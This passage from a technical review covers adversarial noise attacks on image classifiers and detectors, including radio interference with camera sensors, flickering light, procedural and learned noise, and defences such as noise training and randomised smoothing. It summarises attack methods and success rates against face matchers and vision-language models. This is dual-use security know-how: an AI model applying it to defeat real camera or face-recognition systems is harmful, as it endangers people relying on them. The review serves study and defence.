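Man, Li and Gerdes (2024) later published a journal version, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*. It again covers three cameras and several environments, with success rates of up to 100% depending on distance. It also adds a method for detecting the attack. No independent group appears to have repeated the poster's digital test or the single-block test on ImageNet.

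### Radio interference with image sensors

Several groups have since made computer vision systems fail with radio interference. The attacker's control depends on the type of sensor. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) could influence the brightness of individual pixels. An attacker with such fine control doesn't need a noise distribution. CCD sensors are common in scientific and professional cameras, but most other cameras have CMOS sensors, for which interference has so far been much coarser.

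In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing random interference on a classifier. They took 495 ImageNet photographs and simulated the missing rows and strips of false colour that interference causes in images from CMOS sensors. Up to half of the rows were missing, at random positions. They then classified the images with ViT-B/32, a transformer network from 2020. Accuracy fell moderately when rows were only missing, and much more when the missing rows also caused colour strips. The strips accounted for about 74% of the total loss of accuracy.

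So an attacker who can't choose which pixels to disturb can still cause misclassification, and false colour does more damage than lost detail. This fits the finding that classifiers are sensitive to tints. However, Kang and colleagues didn't fit anything to the network, and they simulated the interference. Their simulation method came from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found the synthetic pictures statistically indistinguishable from those of real attacks, so relying on simulation is a smaller weakness than it might be.

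Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced a disturbance that looks more like a tint. Their interference laid translucent red, green and blue bands over the picture without removing any rows. They could change the spacing of the bands but didn't set individual pixels. They recorded 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without interference, and ran six object detectors on the recordings.

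Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell for all six detectors. For YOLOv8n, a small detector, it fell from 0.75 to 0.56, while precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Its errors were mostly missed objects rather than false detections. Recall for Faster R-CNN, a larger detector, fell only from 0.742 to 0.735. The recordings are real, but the experiment tested detection rather than classification, and the researchers tuned the interference for its appearance, not for its effect on the detectors.

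*Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also measures how much coarse interference harms detectors. According to the 2026 detection paper by Zhang and colleagues, such attacks have reduced performance by more than 50% on some tasks.

The clearest recent results on real photographs come from face recognition. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used interference to add moving vertical lines of changing colour to the images from an unmodified phone camera. They filmed pictures of 50 people on a screen and tested seven face matchers, programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They used the same interference setting throughout and did not fit it to any matcher.

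The table gives the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that a matcher rejects, with the threshold set so that the matcher wrongly accepts 1% of different-person pairs. The seventh matcher, a commercial product, can't be set to this threshold.

| Face matcher | No interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| SFace | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| GhostFaceNet | 7.6% | 7.1% |
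| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.06% | 98.3% |

Interference made DINOv3 useless for this task and barely changed the other five rejection rates. At a stricter threshold, the commercial matcher's rejection rate rose from 0% to 22%. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as successful against five of the seven matchers because they count a success for each person whose rejection rate rises at all. By that measure, VGG-Face failed for about half of the people, although its average rejection rate barely changed.

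DINOv3 is a general vision model, while the other five models in the table were trained specifically on faces, so its collapse may be weak evidence about face recognition products. Each comparison also used two frames from the same disturbed recording, and the lines moved between frames, so the two pictures were damaged in different ways. A phone normally compares a new picture with an undisturbed one on file instead.

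They also report that disturbed faces often matched the wrong person. With VGG-Face, for example, this happened in 96% of cases at a threshold that accepts 5% of wrong pairs. At that threshold, a face compared with 49 other people would match at least one of them about 92% of the time by chance, if the comparisons were independent, so interference probably didn't cause most of these errors.

None of these CMOS experiments fitted a noise distribution to a model, so they show that coarse interference can cause errors, but not how much an attacker gains by choosing its parameters. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) fits interference to programs that track objects in video. It simulates the interference so that gradients can pass through the camera, and fits only the positions and widths of a fixed number of stripes. This is still a simulation, and the stripes have chosen positions, whereas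 per-channel noise is spread over the whole picture.

Flickering light gives an attacker similar partial control. Most CMOS cameras expose a picture row by row, so light that changes quickly leaves stripes. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe work by Sayles and colleagues (2021), who used white-box access to a classifier to fit such light and reached success rates of up to 99% on their target model. The attacker can choose a separate colour for each band of rows, which gives more control than setting three channel means but much less than setting every pixel.

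### What is known about newer networks

The original experiments used Inception V3, which dates from 2015, and a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy, far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches. Nobody appears to have published a test of fitted per-channel noise on a current vision model.

The closest evidence comes from an attack that uses coloured light. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a half-transparent coloured triangle to each picture. Nine numbers define the triangle, three for its colour and six for its position, size and shape. The attack fits these numbers separately to each picture by trial and error, using the model's output but no gradients. The paper tests the attack on four versions of CLIP, each choosing among 80 labels for each of 300 photographs.

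| CLIP version | Original pictures | Earlier natural-light attack | Fitted triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 11% |

*Accuracy in digital tests.*

Nine well-chosen numbers were enough to fool models that are much larger and better trained than those in *GhostImage*. A fair control for the choice of numbers would be triangles with random colours and positions, not the natural-light attack, which adds a different kind of light. A uniform tint would probably do less damage than a triangle, which has sharp edges and can cover the most important part of an object.

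Zhao and colleagues then gave the disturbed pictures to captioning models, without refitting the light to those models. Caption scores fell by about 28% for OpenFlamingo and by about 15% for LLaVA-1.6, a larger model. Both are well behind today's models, but the results suggest that light fitted to one network can also work against others that the attacker has no access to.

Research with projectors has meanwhile moved towards more control. *VIPA* (2026) describes an earlier attack that fitted only five numbers, the position and colour of a single spot of light. *VIPA*'s own attack projects a detailed pattern onto the scene and is meant to fool several classifiers from different camera positions. We can't infer from success with such patterns whether three channel means would be enough to fool a classifier.

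We can only predict how fitted per-channel noise would affect a current model by considering the noise's grain and tint separately. Large vision-language models lose little accuracy under grain of σ = 0.1, and a camera that shrinks its pictures removes much of the grain. The tint is harder to judge, because recent networks still make more errors when colours are wrong. An untargeted attack with a strong tint is therefore the most likely to work. A targeted attack is much less promising when the model has many possible labels, since most targeted attacks that used far more than three means already failed against Inception V3.

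## Other noise distributions designed to cause errors

Per-channel noise has only six parameters because the attacker's equipment can't control more. Researchers have also designed noise with more structure, such as a separate mean for every pixel, a pattern of stripes, or a distribution learned by a neural network. Such noise can cause many more errors, but it usually requires much more control over the picture. The number of parameters doesn't reliably show how much control is needed, because an attacker using a detailed pattern defined by only four numbers must still deliver the right value to every pixel.

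### Computing the expected logits without random draws

Man and colleagues estimated the expected logits from 100 random draws because they considered an exact expression too hard to obtain. For one simple kind of network, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, had already derived one. Their network computes

g(x) = B · max(Ax + a, 0) + b

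The first step, Ax + a, is affine, meaning it forms weighted sums of the pixel values and adds constants. The second step, a ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The third step is also affine and produces the logits.

If the input is Gaussian, each weighted sum in the first step is Gaussian too. Let m be its mean and s its standard deviation. After the ReLU, its mean is

m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s)

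where φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve and Φ is again the area to the left of a point. The expected logits follow from applying B and b to these means.

For example, a sum with m = 0 gives 0 without noise, but averages 0.40 with noise of s = 1, because the ReLU sets negative draws to zero. With m = 2, the same noise raises the average only from 2 to 2.01. Grain therefore changes the expected logits mainly through sums close to zero. It always raises the average after the ReLU, and the weights in B determine whether this helps the attacker.

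This formula applies to per-channel noise. A channel mean μ_c shifts m by μ_c times the sum of the weights for that channel, and grain adds σ_c² times the sum of their squares to s². An attacker could therefore fit all six parameters for a network with a single ReLU layer without sampling any noise, though nobody appears to have tried this.

Deeper networks require an approximation. Bibi and colleagues choose one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with linear functions that match those parts of the network near a chosen picture. This leaves a network of the required form. In a follow-up, *Network Moments* (2020), Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues compared the resulting expected logits with averages over 10,000 random draws, using LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits.

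| σ of the noise | Average relative error of the expected logits |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 20.5% |

*Error of the formula on LeNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.*

Relative errors look worse for logits close to zero, so the last row may exaggerate the problem. But whether an attack succeeds depends on the difference between two logits, which can be much smaller than either of them. At σ = 0.1, the formula could easily predict success for an attack that would fail with randomly drawn noise.

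Bibi and colleagues used the formula to predict how often a universal perturbation changes AlexNet's labels, and got 38.62% where the true figure was 38.70%. This was a weak test of the formula, because they built the linear approximation at the already perturbed picture and added only very weak noise, so the approximation was unlikely to be far off. When they designed attacks, they built it at the original picture, and the means of the noise then moved the picture away from that point. A tint would make the formula less accurate in the same way, so an attacker would have to recompute the approximation as the tint grew.

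There is also a formula for the variance of each logit, which would help an attacker choose a safe confidence margin. The 2018 version assumed noise around an all-zero input, and on LeNet it predicted about twice the true variance. Alfadly and colleagues removed this assumption, which reduced the average relative error at σ = 0.05 from 19% to 7%. Their attack objectives still use only the expected logits.

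### A separate mean for every pixel

Both papers use the formula to design Gaussian noise that makes LeNet classify a handwritten 9 as another chosen digit. They minimise the same logit gap as in *GhostImage*, but give each of the picture's 784 pixels its own mean. The means can be up to 30 steps out of 255 in either direction, and all pixels share a standard deviation of at most 1.4 steps. The result is close to an ordinary adversarial pattern with faint noise added.

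Alfadly and colleagues tested the fitted noise by drawing ten samples and running LeNet on each noisy picture. At least 90% of the label changes were to the intended digit. Ten samples would normally be too few for a reliable success rate, but these hardly differ because the random variation around the means is so small. Some target digits were hard to reach within the limit on the means.

In another version, the noise affects only 4% of a digit's pixels, or 2% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph. It changed the classifier's label in a few examples. For the digits, the noise means could be as large as 550 steps, more than twice the range of a pixel, so clipping would remove much of the noise.

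Their largest test used 70 photographs of faces, ten for each of seven emotions, and a variant of AlexNet that recognises the emotion with 64% accuracy. For each photograph, they fitted noise for all six wrong labels. They fixed the standard deviation at 1 and looked for means that were mostly zero and varied smoothly across the face.

The success rate averaged 0.91 across the 42 pairs of emotions. It ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 and was 1.0 for 23 pairs. The hardest task was making the network classify surprised faces as sad. Each pair's rate comes from only ten photographs, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 0.75. In a further test on 30 surprised faces, requiring a wider lead for "sadness" raised the success rate, as the confidence margin does in *GhostImage*.

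These rates don't show what per-channel noise can do, because the noise in this test could change particular features. In one example, the classifier labelled a happy face "sadness" after the noise changed areas around the eyebrows and chin. Per-channel noise on a grey photograph has a single mean, which can only lighten or darken the whole face. The noise in this test gives the same control as the finest grid in *GhostImage*, but without the camera. To test per-channel noise with the same method, researchers would have to force all the means in a channel to be equal.

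### Procedural noise

Procedural noise is a pattern that a short formula generates from a few parameters. Computer graphics artists use it for natural-looking textures such as clouds and wood. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise and showed that it fools image classifiers.

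Perlin noise starts from a grid of points, each with a pseudo-random direction in which the brightness increases. The formula smoothly blends the values from the four nearest grid points at each pixel, then adds finer copies of the pattern. Co and colleagues also passed the result through a sine function, which turns gentle slopes into distinct bands. Their version has four parameters: the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid, the number of copies, and the frequency of the sine.

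Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch, scattered at random points. The patch is a wave that fades out from its centre. The noise's four parameters are the patch's width, the wavelength, the wave's direction, and the number of directions used.

The experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. Each pattern could change a value by at most 16 steps out of 255. For comparison, Co and colleagues used random noise that moved every value up or down by exactly 16 steps. This noise has the largest ℓ2 norm the limit allows, so the patterns had no advantage in size.

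| Pattern | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

*Share of photographs that Inception v3 misclassified with one pattern applied to all of them. Without noise, the share was 22.3%.*

The 10,000 draws of random noise all did about the same harm, so an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing among them. Choosing among the procedural patterns is more useful because their effects differ greatly. Across all the networks, the strongest single patterns led to misclassification of up to 90% of the photographs, including those the network already got wrong (29% for VGG-19). One Perlin pattern caused errors on 87% of photographs with VGG-19 and on 46% with the most resistant network, which had adversarial training.

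An attacker who can try many patterns on each photograph succeeds even more often. For 93.6% of the photographs, at least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns fooled Inception v3. Random noise fooled it on only 46.8%, even though Co and colleagues generated ten times as many draws.

#### Fitting four parameters

They then tuned the Perlin noise parameters against Inception v3 by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the attack's success depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next values to try. The method doesn't need the network's gradients or weights.

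A shared pattern was fitted to between 50 and 500 photographs and tested on the other 5,000. It caused errors on 70% to 73% of the test photographs, compared with 72% to 78% of those used for fitting. This supports the expectation that noise with very few parameters can be fitted on a modest number of photographs and hardly overfits. However, random sampling could also have found a similarly effective pattern, since about 2% of randomly chosen Perlin patterns did as well.

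Fitting a pattern to each photograph took few attempts because the search covered only four parameters. With a limit of 100 queries per photograph, the Perlin attack succeeded on 91.6% of those that the network had classified correctly, after an average of 7 queries. That average excludes failures. If each failure used all 100 queries, the attack needed about 16 queries per success. An earlier attack that searched through all the pixel values succeeded on only 36.7% of photographs with the same limit. It reached 96.9% with 10,000 queries, however, while the Perlin attack, limited to the patterns its four parameters can produce, had barely improved at 1,000 queries.

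Perlin and Gabor noise are even less suited to targeted attacks. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 10% of photographs. The labels that appeared more often were mostly for things that look like the pattern. For example, 38% of the errors caused by one Gabor pattern were "window screen".

#### Few parameters, but full control of the pixels

Procedural noise has four parameters, compared with six for per-channel noise, but it requires a much stronger attacker. The four parameters determine the noise value at every pixel, and the attacker must be able to add that value there. Co and colleagues could do this easily because they added the patterns to digital files. Having only four parameters makes the attacker's search easier, whereas the six parameters of per-channel noise are all that its attacker can control.

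*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) tests two more graphics textures, Simplex and Worley noise, and finds that networks are also vulnerable to them.

### Why correlation between pixels helps

Much of the harm comes from the type of pattern, even without any fitting. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) tested 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and a maximum size of 12 steps. They again compared these with random noise of the same maximum size.

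| Network | Random noise | Unfitted Gabor pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% |

*Share of 5,000 ImageNet photographs whose label changed, for the median pattern.*

ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. A network's error rate under independent noise is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate under spatially structured noise.

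Convolutional networks offer a likely explanation. Their layers slide small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter has four weights in a row, (1, −1, 1, −1), so that it responds to narrow stripes:

- A uniform shift of 0.1 changes its output by 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.
- Independent grain with σ = 0.1 changes its output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 · √4 = 0.2.
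- Stripes of ±0.1 that line up with the weights change its output by 0.4.

With n such weights, grain produces a typical change of 0.1 · √n and stripes produce a change of 0.1 · n. The change from stripes is therefore √n times as large, or 8 times as large for a filter of 8 × 8 pixels. Later layers can increase this difference, because a regular pattern triggers the same filter at regular intervals across the picture and these responses can add up. The responses to grain vary randomly from place to place and partly cancel.

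The advantage of stripes is an example of the gain from correlated pixels that the theorem by Franceschi and colleagues allows.

Co and colleagues point out that networks trained on photographs learn filters that look like Gabor patches and blobs of colour. Gabor filters respond strongly to stripes, and colour-blob filters should respond to tints, but neither responds strongly to grain that is independent at every pixel. This may be why stripes and tints can both be efficient at causing errors while grain is not.

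Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they measured labels rather than filter responses. In the larger study, a Gabor pattern's success was clearly related to its wavelength on all five networks, while its direction hardly mattered. We would expect this if the networks have filters for every direction but respond more to some stripe widths than to others. The same patterns also harmed YOLO v3, a network that locates objects, so the effect isn't limited to classification. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its average precision.

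Training for one kind of noise may not help with another. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) compares methods that train a model for the worst data distribution within a certain distance of its training data. One established method does relatively well on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 but not on Perlin noise. The paper suggests that this method doesn't capture long-range patterns.

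Some remote attackers can produce correlated noise. Radio interference and flickering light both leave stripes, and in some experiments the attacker could adjust their spacing, much as one can adjust the wavelength of a Gabor pattern. Unlike independent grain, wide stripes survive when software shrinks a camera frame. A projector that blurs the grain it projects would also make neighbouring pixels vary together. The per-channel model leaves out these effects, so it may underestimate the harm from real disturbances. But the stripes from these attacks are often much coarser than those in Gabor noise, and it is unclear how well the results for Gabor noise apply to them.

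### Noise distributions learned from a classifier

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, use an optimisation algorithm to choose most of the noise's structure. They look for the noise distribution, within a size limit, that makes a correct label least likely, and approximate it with a mixture of Gaussians. They draw each noise sample from one of the Gaussians at low resolution, then smoothly enlarge it to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels vary together.

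The fit lowers the correct label's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label, with gradients passing through the random draws as in the per-channel fit. Wang and colleagues fitted the noise on training pictures and measured its effect on test pictures. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One version of the noise has the same distribution for every picture, and another has a distribution that depends on the picture's true label.

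| Largest change per value | Uniform noise | Learned, shared | Learned, by label | Gradient attack on every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 86.5% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 0.05% |

*Share of initially correct labels that remain correct.*

At the largest limit, the shared noise causes about ten times as many errors as uniform noise. This is good evidence that a shared noise distribution can work on unseen pictures, which Man and colleagues didn't test for per-channel noise. The shared noise is still far less effective than setting every pixel.

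The attacker controls more here than with per-channel noise, because the means can form a coarse pattern across the picture. This pattern is similar to the grids of coloured blocks in *GhostImage*, but with smooth transitions. Using a mixture seems to add little. In one run with a shared distribution, a single Gaussian had almost all the weight, and 75.0% of labels remained correct, close to the 73.3% for seven Gaussians. The pattern of means probably causes most of the errors, and applying it without the random part would show how many it causes on its own.

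Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but the true minimum is lower if the fit misses the worst distribution. Their results show that this happened. When the noise could adapt to each picture, 84.2% of labels remained correct, more than with shared noise. The worst adaptive noise can't be less harmful than the worst shared noise, because it could use the same distribution for every picture. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that noise with more information about the picture consistently does more harm.

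Dong and colleagues found that, without restrictions, the worst distribution reduces to a single perturbation for each image. Wang and colleagues proved that their measure then equals ordinary worst-case robustness. The distribution therefore needs a minimum amount of randomness, like the minimum σ in *GhostImage*, to describe an attacker who can't control individual pixels.

In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) search for a noise distribution that makes a classifier err with at least a stated probability. They use a statistical confidence bound to turn the measured error rate into a guarantee.

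*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an attack that sets every pixel but still has random results. The algorithm starts from pure noise and repeatedly perturbs every value at random. After each perturbation, it takes a small gradient step that brings the picture closer to the original while making the classifier more likely to err. Each run ends with a different picture, so the results form a distribution. But the algorithm corrects individual pixels after the noise is drawn, which an attacker shining light into a camera can't do.

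## Defences against random and fitted noise

A classifier can learn to ignore grain, which is noise that varies from pixel to pixel, because a defender can generate as many training examples as needed. Training on grain does little against a tint, which shifts a whole channel at once. But a tint has only three parameters, so a defender can train on the range of possible tints or remove the tint. Neither is practical for perturbations with thousands of free values.

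### Training on noisy pictures

The simplest defence adds random noise to the training pictures and keeps their labels. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch and leaving the other half clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures. A single noise strength of about σ = 0.5 worked best. This noise is so strong that clipping sets many channel values to their minimum or maximum.

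How much training on noise helps depends heavily on the details of the training. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 from scratch, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4 for each image, and its accuracy on the compressed ImageNet-C files rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues started from a pretrained Inception v3, fixed σ at 0.4 and kept half of each batch clean, which raised accuracy on the same files from 41.6% to 49.5%.

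### Training against a learned noise distribution

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise fitted to the classifier, in a method they call Adversarial Noise Training. A small neural network, the generator, turns Gaussian noise into the noise added to the picture. It consists of 1 × 1 convolutions, which compute each output pixel from the same pixel of the input, with the same weights everywhere. The output noise is therefore independent from pixel to pixel and has the same distribution at every pixel. Per-channel noise shares these properties, but the generator's noise can also have a distribution of any shape, and its three channels can vary together.

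The generator's parameters φ maximise the classifier's average loss,

max_φ E_x E_δ [loss(f(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Scaling every draw to the same length ε stops the generator from winning by simply making the noise stronger. The outer average runs over a whole dataset, so this is a shared fit, and the attack is untargeted.

To measure how harmful the noise was, they strengthened each draw until the classifier made an error, and recorded the median length of the noise over the test pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 needed a length of 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for learned noise. At the network's usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, these lengths correspond to typical changes of 0.10 and 0.04 per value. This is good evidence that a shared, learned noise distribution can cause errors at a much smaller length than Gaussian noise, even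 though it cannot set individual pixels.

The defence trained the classifier and the generator in turns. Half of each batch was clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier wouldn't lose its robustness to them. The generator was regularly restarted from scratch because it could get stuck on one kind of noise. Four new generators were then trained against the finished classifier.

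| Training | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| With Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial Noise Training | 136.7 | 95.4 |

*Median length of the noise that makes ResNet-50 err. The learned noise is an average over four generators.*

Training on Gaussian noise doubled the network's tolerance of both kinds of noise, so learned noise remained more effective. Adversarial Noise Training raised the tolerance of learned noise sixfold. This test is fair because new generators were fitted to the defended network, as an attacker's would be. But a generator may miss the worst distribution, so 95.4 is only an upper limit on the noise length an attacker needs.

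The gains on ImageNet-C were largest for noise.

| Training | Clean pictures | Noise (3 kinds) | Other damage (12 kinds) | Brightness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% | 68% |
| With Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 47.1% | 68% |
| Adversarial Noise Training | 76.0% | 65% | 47.7% | 70% |

*Accuracy of ResNet-50, averaged over five severities.*

Both methods more than doubled accuracy under noise, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. They made almost no difference to accuracy under brightness changes, the corruption in the benchmark that most resembles a tint.

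### Whether the learned noise contained a tint

The generator could produce noise with a non-zero mean. Rusak and colleagues tested generators of several sizes, and the parameter counts are correct only if each layer adds constants, which can shift a whole channel. But they don't report the mean of the learned noise, and they plotted its distribution only after converting the noise to grey, which would hide most of a colour shift.

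In a linear classifier, favouring some colours over others shortens the required zero-mean noise by a factor of at most √3 ≈ 1.7, even if the channels vary together. The learned noise was about 2.5 times as efficient as Gaussian noise, so something else must have contributed. It could have been a tint, but a deep network might also respond strongly to sparse, intense specks. Applying the mean of the learned noise without its grain would show whether a tint was responsible.

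The smallest generator had a single layer with 12 parameters, presumably nine weights that mix the three channels and three constants. It can therefore produce only Gaussian noise with a mean for each channel and correlations between channels, which is a slightly more general form of per-channel noise. A ResNet-50 trained against it reached 49.5% on ImageNet-C, about the same as the 49.4% from training on plain Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues don't report how little of this noise was enough to fool the ordinary network. That measurement would have come close to testing the 2019 poster's threat model.

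### Randomised smoothing

Training on noise gives no guarantee. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, does. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the classifier gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

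R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. R is called the certified radius, and σ is the strength of the defender's own noise.

The formula is the half-space formula from the attack on a linear classifier, used in the other direction. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the noisy copies move with it, and some that had the right label may now have a wrong one. The share of copies with the right label falls most if that label's region ends at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. For example, R is 0.58 when σ = 0.25 and p = 99%.

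The defender can't know p exactly, so they calculate R from a lower confidence limit on p, estimated from a finite number of draws. This limits the radius even if every draw gets the right label. At 99.9% confidence, R can't exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 draws or 3.8σ with 100,000. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the maximum as around 4σ.

A larger σ therefore allows larger radii but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, the average radius for correctly classified pictures rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as σ grew. When errors counted as zero, the average peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

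### The certified radius compared with a tint

A green tint of 0.1 in a 32 × 32 picture has a length of 3.2. The table converts recent certified radii for CIFAR-10 into green tints of the same length. The first three rows come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 pictures. The last row comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which lets the strength of the noise depend on the picture.

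| Certified radius | Green tint of the same length | Pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.008 (2 steps out of 255) | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.016 (4 steps) | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.031 (8 steps) | 39.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.078 (20 steps) | 3.1% |

*Share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a correct label that is guaranteed up to the given radius.*

Current certificates do not reach a green tint of 0.1. In the tests by Sun and colleagues (2025), σ was at most 1, and 10,000 draws then limit the certified radius to just under 3.2, which is too small for this tint. More draws would raise that limit, but at least 99.93% of a picture's noisy copies would have to get the right label at σ = 1. A strong classifier with a denoiser in front of it, used without extra training for this noise, got only 48% of the pictures right at σ = 1, even with no attack.

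Newer work mostly improves the results for small radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains of 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1.0. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still evaluates its smoothed CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 0.25. Another family of defences limits how fast the logits can change, which gives certificates without random draws. *LipNeXt* (2026), which uses a large network of this type, reports results only up to a radius of 0.42, equivalent to a green tint of about three steps.

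Certified radii in other norms are also too small to cover the same tint. The tint's ℓ1 norm is 102.4, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy only for ℓ1 radii up to 3. The tint's ℓ∞ norm is 25.5 steps, and the certificates for single values in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* go up to only 16 steps.

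The gap is wider for larger pictures. In a 224 × 224 picture, a green tint of 0.1 has a length of 22.4. The best ImageNet results that Lei and colleagues list certify 25% of pictures at a radius of 2.5, which covers a green tint of less than three steps out of 255.

An attack can fail even without a certificate against it. The certificate has to hold for the worst perturbation of a given length, and a tint is rarely the worst. It also has to hold for grain in which an attacker has chosen every value, although the values are actually random. Grain with σ = 0.1 in a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 5.5, far beyond any of these radii, but the chance that it points straight at the decision boundary is negligible.

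The majority vote itself is unlikely to stop a tint. With two classes and a flat boundary, the defender's noise is as likely to push a copy one way as the other, so most copies get the same label as the tinted picture would without noise. Any benefit has to come from training on noise or from the vote smoothing out a curved boundary.

The method is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with 100,000 draws each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or almost two minutes per picture. Lei and colleagues reduced the time per picture to 6 seconds with 10,000 draws and a more efficient network. Returning a label without a certificate takes perhaps 100 draws, but a camera that records 30 frames a second would still need 3,000 classifications a second.

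### Smoothing over tints instead of pixels

A defender who expects an attacker to tint the image can add random tints before classifying it. *TSS* (2020) describes this approach for several image changes, including changes in brightness. The defender adds the same random number to every pixel, classifies the result, and repeats this with new numbers. If an attacker has already raised the brightness by b and the defender adds a random ε, the total shift is b + ε. The argument for the certified radius applies to this single number, so the radius does not depend on the number of pixels.

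If the random shift has a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula certifies brightness changes of up to 0.4 when at least 91% of the randomly shifted pictures get the right label. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports certificates for changes from −0.4 to 0.4 on 69% of the test pictures, compared with 68% for the method from *TSS*. A shift of 0.4 has a length of 22 even in a 32 × 32 picture, many times what smoothing over pixels can certify.

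The same reasoning should work for three random numbers, one for each channel. With random tints that have a standard deviation of 0.1 per channel, guaranteeing the label against a green tint of 0.1 would require the right label on at least 84% of draws. Clipping breaks the guarantee because the amount of light added can't be recovered from a value that has been clipped to 1. The guarantee also covers only exact tints, so any added grain needs a separate certificate. More complicated combinations quickly become difficult to certify. *General Lipschitz* reports 62% for contrast and brightness together, but 6% when small shifts in position are added, even with narrower ranges for contrast and brightness.

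### Adding noise only when classifying

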